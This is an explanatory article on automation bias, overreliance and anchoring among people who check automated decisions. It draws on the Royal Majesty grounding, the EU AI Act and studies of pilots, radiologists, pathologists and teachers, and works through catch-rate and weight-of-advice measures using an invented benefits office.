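# Overreliance and anchoring in people who supervise automated decisions, and what reduces them

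## What a supervisor of automated decisions does, and how errors get past

Many organisations let software propose or take decisions and have a person check it. Doctors review the output of diagnostic programs, pilots monitor automated flight decks, and caseworkers sign off benefit decisions that an algorithm has prepared. The supervisor is the person who checks an automated system's decisions or recommendations and can change or stop them. A recommendation is the system's output on one case, which the supervisor may accept or override. Supervision only works if the supervisor notices when the system is wrong. Supervisors often miss errors because they trust the system too much or hold on to the first judgement they see or form. Researchers have studied both tendencies for decades, especially in aviation and medicine, and European Union law addresses one of them.

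### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Without satellite data the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the bridge. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they were satellite fixes, because its manufacturer had not programmed it to read the receiver's marker for invalid data. Wind and sea pushed the ship slowly to the west-south-west.

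Most of the officers' safeguards drew on the same faulty source. Every hour an officer plotted the position by hand on a paper chart, using coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the screen wherever the ship really was. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once both figures came from the same compass and speed log, they barely differed and the alarm did not sound. The depth alarm was set to zero, the harbour setting. At the usual 3 metres, it could have warned the bridge up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on land, was independent of the GPS and, as far as the NTSB could tell, in working order. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found the two positions about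 a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for that buoy, though glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it visually. When the captain rang to ask, he said the ship had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 nautical miles west of the lanes.

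The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket radio towers not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. The next buoy in the lanes never appeared, but he told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal some 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. No one was injured, but the grounding cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. According to the NTSB, the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, though the log times in its report give closer to 33 and a half.

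The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first. It also listed the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The equipment had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source for their position. The NTSB described them as "sailing the map display". The captain supervised the officers fairly diligently. He visited the bridge often and asked about both buoys. But his officers relied on the display to answer him, and when he checked for himself, he looked at the same display and at a chart plotted from the same receiver.

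### The terms

Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong and the supervisor could have known it was wrong. With a broken Loran-C, thick fog and no lookouts, the same officers on the same course might have had no way of knowing, and so have been unlucky rather than overreliant. Underreliance, which means rejecting the system's output when it is right, gets too little attention. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, observe that studies which trace automation bias to excessive trust hardly mention it. Separate research on "algorithm aversion" documents people who avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperforms them.

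Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is checking a system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The two overlap, but complacency can last for years without an error revealing it, as it may have on the Royal Majesty while the GPS was working. The maker of the ship's autopilot had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that functions faultlessly.

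The resulting errors are of two kinds, a distinction Jovchevski and colleagues take from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and others. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down the healthy engine because an automated checklist points to it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot leaves a drift in altitude uncorrected because no alert has sounded. The officers of the Royal Majesty made both errors when they accepted a wrong position from the display and took the position alarm's silence as a sign that all was well.

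Anchoring is the pull of a first value or judgement on the final one. Fixation is keeping to an early plan or diagnosis after evidence contradicts it. The chief officer's handling of the buoy looks like anchoring, because he already had a position in mind and used it to interpret an ambiguous radar echo. The second officer's response to a missing buoy is closer to fixation, since he explained its absence without revising the position. Both tendencies also occur without automation. A doctor can anchor on her own first diagnosis, just as a supervisor of automated decisions can anchor on the system's judgement or on one they formed before seeing it. Psychologists have studied the causes of both in experiments, and those causes affect which remedies could work.

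### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The errors that supervisors miss depend on how they supervise. In case-by-case approval, no decision takes effect until the supervisor accepts it. In monitoring, the system acts on its own while the supervisor watches, and its actions stand unless the supervisor intervenes. The officers of the Royal Majesty supervised in this way. An auditor reviews decisions after they have taken effect, usually by checking a sample, and can reverse some of them or report a pattern, but the people affected have already lived with the result.

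In a hypothetical benefits office, an automated system produces 1,000 recommendations each week on whether to grant a claim and how much to pay. Staff review all of them before any letter goes out. Fifty of the recommendations are wrong, but the staff do not know which. Some would refuse people who qualify, and others would pay people who do not.

A member of staff who accepts every recommendation without opening a file will make the right decision 95% of the time, which looks like good work in most performance reports, but will correct none of the 50 wrong recommendations. Overriding more often doesn't necessarily reduce errors. If the staff correct 30 of the wrong recommendations but also overturn 30 of the 950 right ones, the office sends out 20 + 30 = 50 wrong decisions, as many as it would with no review. Some of the errors would affect different people, which may matter a good deal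 to those people. Any measure against overreliance should therefore also be judged by how often it leads staff to overturn correct recommendations, which is underreliance.

The same office could instead let the letters go out automatically while staff watch running totals, with the power to halt the system. Staff would have a fair chance of noticing a sudden jump in refusals but almost no chance of noticing a single misread payslip. Or the office could audit a random 100 of last week's 1,000 decisions. The sample would contain about 5 of the 50 errors on average, and the other 45 would stand unless the auditors recognised a pattern and looked for more. Of these arrangements, only case-by-case approval gives a person the chance to stop every error in advance. It also requires the most attention, even though 19 out of every 20 files need no intervention.

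### Weak and strong automation bias

Whether a supervisor failed to look or looked and deferred anyway matters in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias, in which the person relies on the system's cue, or the absence of one, without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as close to complacency and plausibly a matter of negligence. In the strong form, people defer to the system as a higher authority than the evidence in front of them, and so give up the judgement they were there to provide.

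Suppose the system in the invented office recommends refusing a claim because it has counted a one-off back payment as monthly income. The payslips are in the file. A caseworker who accepts the refusal without opening them shows the weak form. Her colleague shows the strong form if she opens them, sees that the income figure cannot be right, and still accepts the refusal because she thinks the system must have information she lacks. Putting the payslips on the same screen as the recommendation might help the first caseworker, but it would do little for the second, who has already read them. She needs a reason to believe that the system can make this kind of mistake, and the authority to say so.

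Real cases do not always fit neatly into one form. The officers who never compared the GPS properly with the Loran-C fit the weak form. The second officer had more evidence of a problem, including a missing buoy and reports of lights that did not belong there, so his case is closer to the strong form. But he never looked the lights up on a chart, so he may not have understood what they indicated. Deference was clearer in Iraq in 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries fired on a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew. According to the investigations that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, the operators acted on the system's automated threat classification although they had seen that it was unreliable.

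Jovchevski and colleagues also do not consider a person biased if no contrary evidence was available. They would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which moves responsibility for those errors from the caseworker to whoever set the workload. These limits seem right as a rule about blame. They are less helpful to someone designing supervision, because the claimant is wrongly refused whether the caseworker was deferential, careless or had only forty seconds for the file.

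### Automation bias in law, and the objection to it

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias named in any norm of EU law.

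These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, a law firm's note of 3 December 2026, confirms both dates. The dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

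Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that Annex III covers access to essential services, so a real benefits office like the invented one would probably fall under the December 2027 date. If the office is a public authority, it might have until 2 August 2030, which *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

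The Act requires little on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, while the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation whose staff check its decisions. The deployer must assign competent people to the task, but Article 14 does not oblige it to make them aware of the bias. Enforcement will also be hard, because to prove that a caseworker over-relied on a recommendation, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody can say with certainty.

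A more basic objection is that people may be incapable of the task. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that prescribe such oversight and found that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people are able to oversee algorithmic decisions. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the functions these policies require, and that the policies do harm by helping vendors and agencies shirk accountability for what the algorithm does. Green has since added that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (remarks reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

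Laux and Ruschemeier come closest to answering Green, though their article is not a rebuttal. They would keep human oversight and base it on evidence. They argue that the technical standards that detail the Act's requirements should refer to the latest research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for meeting those standards. People's ability to supervise can also vary with the design of the system. The NTSB judged that the Royal Majesty would probably not have grounded if its automation had suited its officers better. If so, finding that people supervise badly under one arrangement doesn't establish how well they would supervise under another.

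The reply narrows Green's objection without removing it. Green would still allow oversight by individuals, but before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify using the algorithm, support any proposed form of human oversight with empirical evidence, and then obtain democratic public approval. The disagreement is mostly over what an agency may do while that evidence is missing. Green has the stronger case here, because an untested safeguard can reassure people without catching any errors. To meet his standard, the benefits office would have to do more than say that a caseworker reviews every recommendation. It would have to show how many of the 50 wrong recommendations its staff correct in a normal week, and how many of the 950 right ones they wrongly change.

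## Why supervisors hold on to an early judgement

An office that wants to meet Green's standard can count the errors its staff miss, but to reduce that number it also has to know why they miss them. A caseworker may start from the system's figure and not move far enough from it, or think only of evidence that supports it. She may also never open the file, or read it without taking in what it contains. Psychologists have explanations for each of these failures, and experiments with pilots, radiologists, pathologists and teachers give some idea of how often wrong advice changes an expert's decision.

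### Two explanations of anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

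Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by insufficient adjustment. People start from the first number, adjust it in the direction that seems right, and stop too early. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, added that people stop early because they settle on the first value that seems plausible. Suppose the benefits system proposes a monthly payment of €620 and the caseworker suspects it is too high. From what she knows of the claim, anything between €480 and €560 would look defensible. She adjusts down from €620 and stops at €560. If the system had proposed €400, she would have adjusted up and stopped at €480. If this explanation is correct, anchoring should get worse when people are hurried or tired, because adjusting takes effort.

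Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed a different process, selective accessibility. To decide whether the true value is above or below the anchor, people first consider whether it might equal the anchor and search their memory for evidence that it does. That evidence then comes to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. In one experiment, participants compared either the height or the width of the Brandenburg Gate with a given number and then estimated one of the two dimensions. The number had more effect when both questions were about the same dimension. If participants had only been adjusting from a number, the dimension in the first question should not have mattered much.

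With selective accessibility, the caseworker would ask herself whether €620 could be right and notice the high rent, the two children and a month with low wages. These facts are real and all support a high payment, but she wouldn't think of the savings account, which would reduce it. Giving her more time might not help, because she could spend it finding more evidence of the same kind. She would have to look deliberately for reasons why the figure might be wrong.

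Both explanations may be correct. Epley and Gilovich found the clearest signs of adjustment when people came up with the starting value themselves, while selective accessibility seems to fit values supplied by someone else. A supervisor who forms her own view first could therefore err for a different reason than one who reads the recommendation first. Most experiments on AI advice can't distinguish the two processes, because both leave the final answer too close to the starting value.

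### Looking less, and looking without noticing

Anchoring affects how people weigh evidence, but supervisors often miss errors because they never attend to the evidence. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which had mostly been treated as separate problems, and argued that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People rarely find errors when they check a system that is nearly always right, so they turn to tasks that visibly need doing. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

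*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without prompts from an AI system. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time with the AI, which probably explains some of these omission errors. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening programme would normally see.

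People can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss operators who called up readings that contradicted an automated diagnosis but followed the diagnosis anyway, apparently without noticing the conflict. This resembles inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

Such cases do not fit well into Jovchevski and colleagues' division between weak and strong automation bias. A caseworker who opens the payslips but doesn't register the back payment has consulted the evidence, so her error is not the weak form. It is not the strong form either, because she never knowingly put the system's judgement above her own. The distinction also matters for record-keeping, because if the office logs which documents its staff open, the log will show that she checked the payslips.

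### Steady reliability and rare errors

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested what happens when automation performs at the same level for a long time. Volunteers kept a cursor on a target and managed fuel levels by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most of the faults, leaving the volunteers to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Volunteers caught about 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they did very well either way.

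Steady reliability therefore led the volunteers to miss faults when it was combined with other work. The benefits system makes about 50 errors in every 1,000 recommendations, week after week, and the caseworkers who check it also answer the telephone and deal with appeals. These conditions are close to those in which the volunteers missed most of the faults, although the volunteers watched gauges for hours, whereas the caseworkers read files for months.

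People can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when no automation is present. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed about 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

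A more accurate system can still let fewer errors through, even if its supervisors miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 images, people who miss 7% of 500 objects miss 35, while people who miss 30% of 10 objects miss 3. If the benefits office improved its system so that it made 10 errors a week instead of 50, its staff would probably catch a smaller share of them, but fewer wrong decisions might still reach claimants. The office would be wrong, though, to assume that staff who caught 60% of the errors in a poor system would catch 60% in a good one.

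### The cockpit experiments

The first experiments on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students carry out a flight task that included watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended actions, and it was right most of the time. The students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid did not announce a problem, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

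This design supports a causal conclusion about omission errors, because a group without the aid faced the same events and missed very few of them. The commission errors are harder to explain. A student who followed a wrong instruction might have not looked at the gauges, looked without noticing, or decided that the computer knew better. Another limitation is that the participants were students with nothing at stake.

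Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already studied professional pilots in the 1998 experiment that separated omission from commission errors, and found that they made both kinds. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, many also remembered seeing cues that would have confirmed the automated warning but had never been there. This is a reason to be cautious when asking supervisors why they accepted a wrong recommendation, since a caseworker may sincerely recall checking a payslip she never opened.

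In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A second caseworker who sees the same recommendation may therefore catch fewer errors than the office expects.

### False suggestions to radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. The next 40 included 12 that were wrong.

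| Experience of the radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but little when it was right. Even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

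Dratsch and colleagues never had the radiologists read without suggestions, a limitation noted in Diagnostic Imaging's report of the study, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure how much harm the suggestions did. The columns also compare different mammograms, and some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify even without advice. Sánchez adds that the suggestions did not come from a working AI, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate could have pushed the results in either direction. Frequent errors give radiologists a chance to become suspicious, whereas in normal practice they might go weeks without seeing one.

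In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because the scans were the same both times, their difficulty cannot explain the change among the inexperienced readers.

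Beginners were the most susceptible in both studies, but the results for the most experienced readers differed. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, so its finding of "no change" among the experts rests on very few people. The benefits office cannot safely conclude that it can leave its senior caseworkers unchecked.

### Pathologists with and without a time limit

Both radiology experiments asked readers to put images into categories. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied numerical estimates, which show how far a person moves towards the advice as well as whether they accept it. In the study, 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The experts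 first worked alone, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 decisions made with AI, an expert moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all the decisions. An organisation that tracked only average error would have missed that these changes introduced slightly more mistakes than they corrected.

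The 7% is a share of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it is a poor guide to how often experts give way when the AI is wrong. The experts also did not repeat the task without the AI. An expert who estimates 27% on one day may well estimate 24% two weeks later, and if the AI's estimate was also below the threshold, that change would count as automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies found similar rates, between 6% and 11%. This makes the figure less likely to be an accident of one sample, but it doesn't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

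To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

The experts seem to have recognised some of the bad predictions, though perhaps fewer than these weights suggest. Because of how the first group was defined, it contains many cases in which the expert's first attempt was unusually poor. Second attempts at such cases tend to be better even without help, so the expert would appear to have moved towards good advice.

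Each expert assessed half of the images against a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, as we would expect from insufficient adjustment. However, the number of right answers turned wrong was the same in both conditions, at 19 out of 280. Those errors were larger on average with the countdown (27.8 percentage points versus 19.4), but they were few and varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

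Earlier research on time pressure is also mixed. Among the studies Rosbach and colleagues cite, time pressure strengthened anchoring in one on predicting students' performance, had no effect in one on consumer prices, and reduced reliance on the aid in one on automated decision aids. A countdown on each image also differs from a normal working day, when the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting. A caseworker with forty seconds per file may well rely more on the recommendation, but this evidence doesn't show how many more errors she would let through.

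More experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight, and those who felt more confident while using the AI gave it more. They rated their confidence when they submitted each estimate, so it may have been as much a result of agreeing with the AI as a cause.

### The same wrong score with two labels

In the medical experiments it is hard to separate the effect of the advice from that of knowing it came from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated them by changing only the stated source of the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, and said that the score came from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so any teacher could work out the fair score. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which had four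 correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others', which had one correct answer and deserved a 2.

When the score was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair score if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label moved grades 0.30 points further from the fair score, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. When the score was too lenient, they found no significant effect. The plausible range for lenient scores was from 0.63 points closer to the fair score with the AI label to 0.41 points further away, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh scores.

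The label accounts for only a small part of the error the teachers left uncorrected. The harsh score was three points too low, and teachers corrected only about half of that under either label. Some of the remainder may come from anchoring on the 5, but no group graded the exercise without seeing a score first, so the experiment can't show how much.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect on harsh scores to teachers' belief that the AI grader was competent, but this explanation is doubtful. They asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human's for both harsh and lenient scores. The finding that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred more is also tentative, because the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance.

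Nobody has tested this result on benefit decisions. If it holds there, it would matter most for people whom the system wrongly refuses or underpays, because a caseworker might accept a recommendation that is too strict when she would have questioned the same decision from a colleague.

### When following the system is reasonable

In many of these results, people who move towards the advice may be behaving sensibly, because an adviser who is usually right deserves attention. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark on which people should move about halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice, and note that people typically move only about 30% of the way. If two estimates are unbiased, equally accurate and independent, averaging them gives the smallest expected error. A more accurate adviser should get more than half of the weight.

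By that standard, a weight of 0.44 on the AI shows that it influenced the pathologists, but not that they were biased. Its influence improved their estimates. Rosbach and colleagues define anchoring as a systematic shift towards the AI's prediction, but anyone who used good advice well would also shift towards it. There is also evidence that experts give AI too little weight, including a study of radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

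In the cockpit and grading experiments, following the advice is harder to defend as sensible, because the participants had better evidence in front of them. The students knew that the gauges were always right, and the teachers could count the correct answers. The adviser's record gave neither group a reason to override that evidence. Following a machine might still be no different from following a person. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

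Suppose the system at the benefits office only recommends granting or refusing a claim, and is still right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A caseworker who skims each file is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She will disagree with it in about 140 cases and be wrong in 95 of them. If she always followed her own view, she would correct 45 of the system's 50 errors but overturn 95 correct recommendations, leaving 100 wrong decisions. If she always deferred, she would catch none of the system's errors, but there would be only 50 wrong decisions. Deferring is therefore the better policy as long as she only skims.

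Now suppose she reads the payslips and is right 99% of the time. She disagrees with the system in about 59 cases, and the system is wrong in nearly 50 of them. Following her own view leaves about 10 wrong decisions, while deferring still leaves 50. Deferring is now overreliance, because she has good enough evidence to tell when the system is wrong.

How much weight a recommendation should get depends on how much checking comes before it, and the recommendation can itself reduce that checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight and also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A caseworker could likewise distrust the system in general but leave the payslips unopened in the cases where the system seems most certain.

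## Measuring how many errors the supervisor catches

An office has to measure for itself how many wrong recommendations its caseworkers let through, because experiments on radiologists, teachers and students can't establish that number. It should do this before it changes anything, so that it has a baseline to compare later results with.

### Taking a baseline

The office first needs the correct decisions for a set of ordinary files. An experienced caseworker, the second reader, decides each file from the documents without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision, since either could influence her. Where the rules leave room for doubt, two such readers can decide separately, and the office should report how often they disagree.

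The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the supervisor corrects. The wrong override rate is the share of its right recommendations that the supervisor changes. The net benefit of supervision is the number of errors the supervisor corrects minus the number the supervisor introduces. In the example from the first section, the staff corrected 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and overturned 30 of the 950 right ones. Their catch rate was 60%, their wrong override rate was 3.2%, and their net benefit was zero.

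This calculation gives every error the same weight. An office that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a small overpayment can give wrongful refusals a higher weight, as long as it chooses the weights before it sees the results. The office also has to decide what counts as a correction. If the caseworker changes a wrong recommendation but the final decision is still wrong, that should count as a miss, for example when the system proposes €620, the right amount is €500 and she pays €590.

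Deciding all 1,000 files twice would be expensive, and a small random sample would contain too few errors to be useful. Sorting the files by whether the caseworkers changed or accepted the recommendation is more efficient. If they changed 60 recommendations and accepted 940, the second reader can check all 60 changes and a random 200 of the acceptances. Suppose she finds that 30 of the changes were corrections and that 4 of the 200 accepted recommendations (2%) were wrong. This suggests that the caseworkers missed about 19 errors among the 940 and had a catch rate of 30 / (30 + 19), or 61%.

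One week of sampling is not enough to estimate the catch rate precisely. With 4 errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 5 to 47, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 85%. Ten weeks with similar results would narrow that range to roughly 54% to 69%.

### Why the agreement rate is a poor substitute

The agreement rate, which is the share of recommendations that supervisors accept, is much easier to collect because the software records it automatically and nobody has to work out the right answers. But teams with very different catch rates can have the same agreement rate. Each of the teams below changed 60 recommendations out of 1,000, so each agreed with the system 94% of the time.

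| Team | Wrong recommendations corrected (of 50) | Right recommendations overturned (of 950) | Net benefit | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file closely | 45 | 15 | +30 | 20 |
| The office in the baseline week | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Changes files at random | 3 | 57 | −54 | 104 |

The agreement rate sets only an upper limit on the catch rate. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a team accepts 98% of the total, it has changed 20, so it has corrected at most 20 of the errors and possibly none.

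Overall accuracy has a similar weakness, since a caseworker who accepts everything is still right 95% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that went beyond agreement and accuracy, and found that researchers still don't agree on what to measure instead. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so most of these measures have had little testing on people who supervise decisions for a living.

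High agreement can also occur when the system has little effect. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between studies. Clinicians who read MRI scans held strongly to their first judgement, which limited how much the AI could help them.

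### What a recorded first judgement adds

If a caseworker records her own decision before she sees the recommendation, the office can tell whether the recommendation changed her mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and others that distinguishes four outcomes.

The table below uses the earlier example of the caseworker who skims 1,000 files, is right 90% of the time and disagrees with the system in 140 cases.

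| Her first judgement | Recommendation | Her final decision | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Correct self-reliance | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 76 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | Incorrect self-reliance | 19 |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her own judgement when she was right and the system was wrong, here 27 / 45 = 0.60. Relative AI reliance is how often she switched to the system's answer when it was right and she was wrong, here 76 / 95 = 0.80. A perfect supervisor would score 1 on both. Someone who always defers scores 0 on self-reliance and 1 on AI reliance, and someone who never changes her mind scores the reverse.

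In the remaining 860 cases, her first judgement matches the recommendation. Von Felten and colleagues exclude such cases because they can't tell whether she relied on the system or on her own reading of the file. The exclusion is reasonable for a measure of influence, but the office can't ignore these cases, because in 5 of them she and the system are both wrong and the decision goes out uncorrected. Her catch rate is therefore 27 out of 50, or 54%, although her relative self-reliance is 0.60.

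The scheme's definition of "over-reliance" is also narrower than the one given earlier. If the payslips would have revealed the mistake in those 5 cases and she didn't read them properly, she over-relied on the system without changing her mind. The four outcomes also leave out cases where she and the system propose different wrong payment amounts.

The office should calculate the ratios separately for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used an AI system to help them tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. When the system's training data contained too many dengue cases, people were worse at judging when to rely on it. A benefits system that is biased towards refusal could have a similar effect, and an overall average might hide it.

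Recording a first judgement also changes the work being measured. If caseworkers normally see the recommendation first, the ratios describe how they behave in the test, and their everyday performance could be better or worse.

### Weight of advice

For amounts of money, the office can measure how far a caseworker moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

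A caseworker works out a monthly payment of €500, sees that the system recommends €620, and settles on €560. Her weight of advice is (560 − 500) / (620 − 500) = 60 / 120 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her original figure, a weight of 1 means she adopted the recommendation, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

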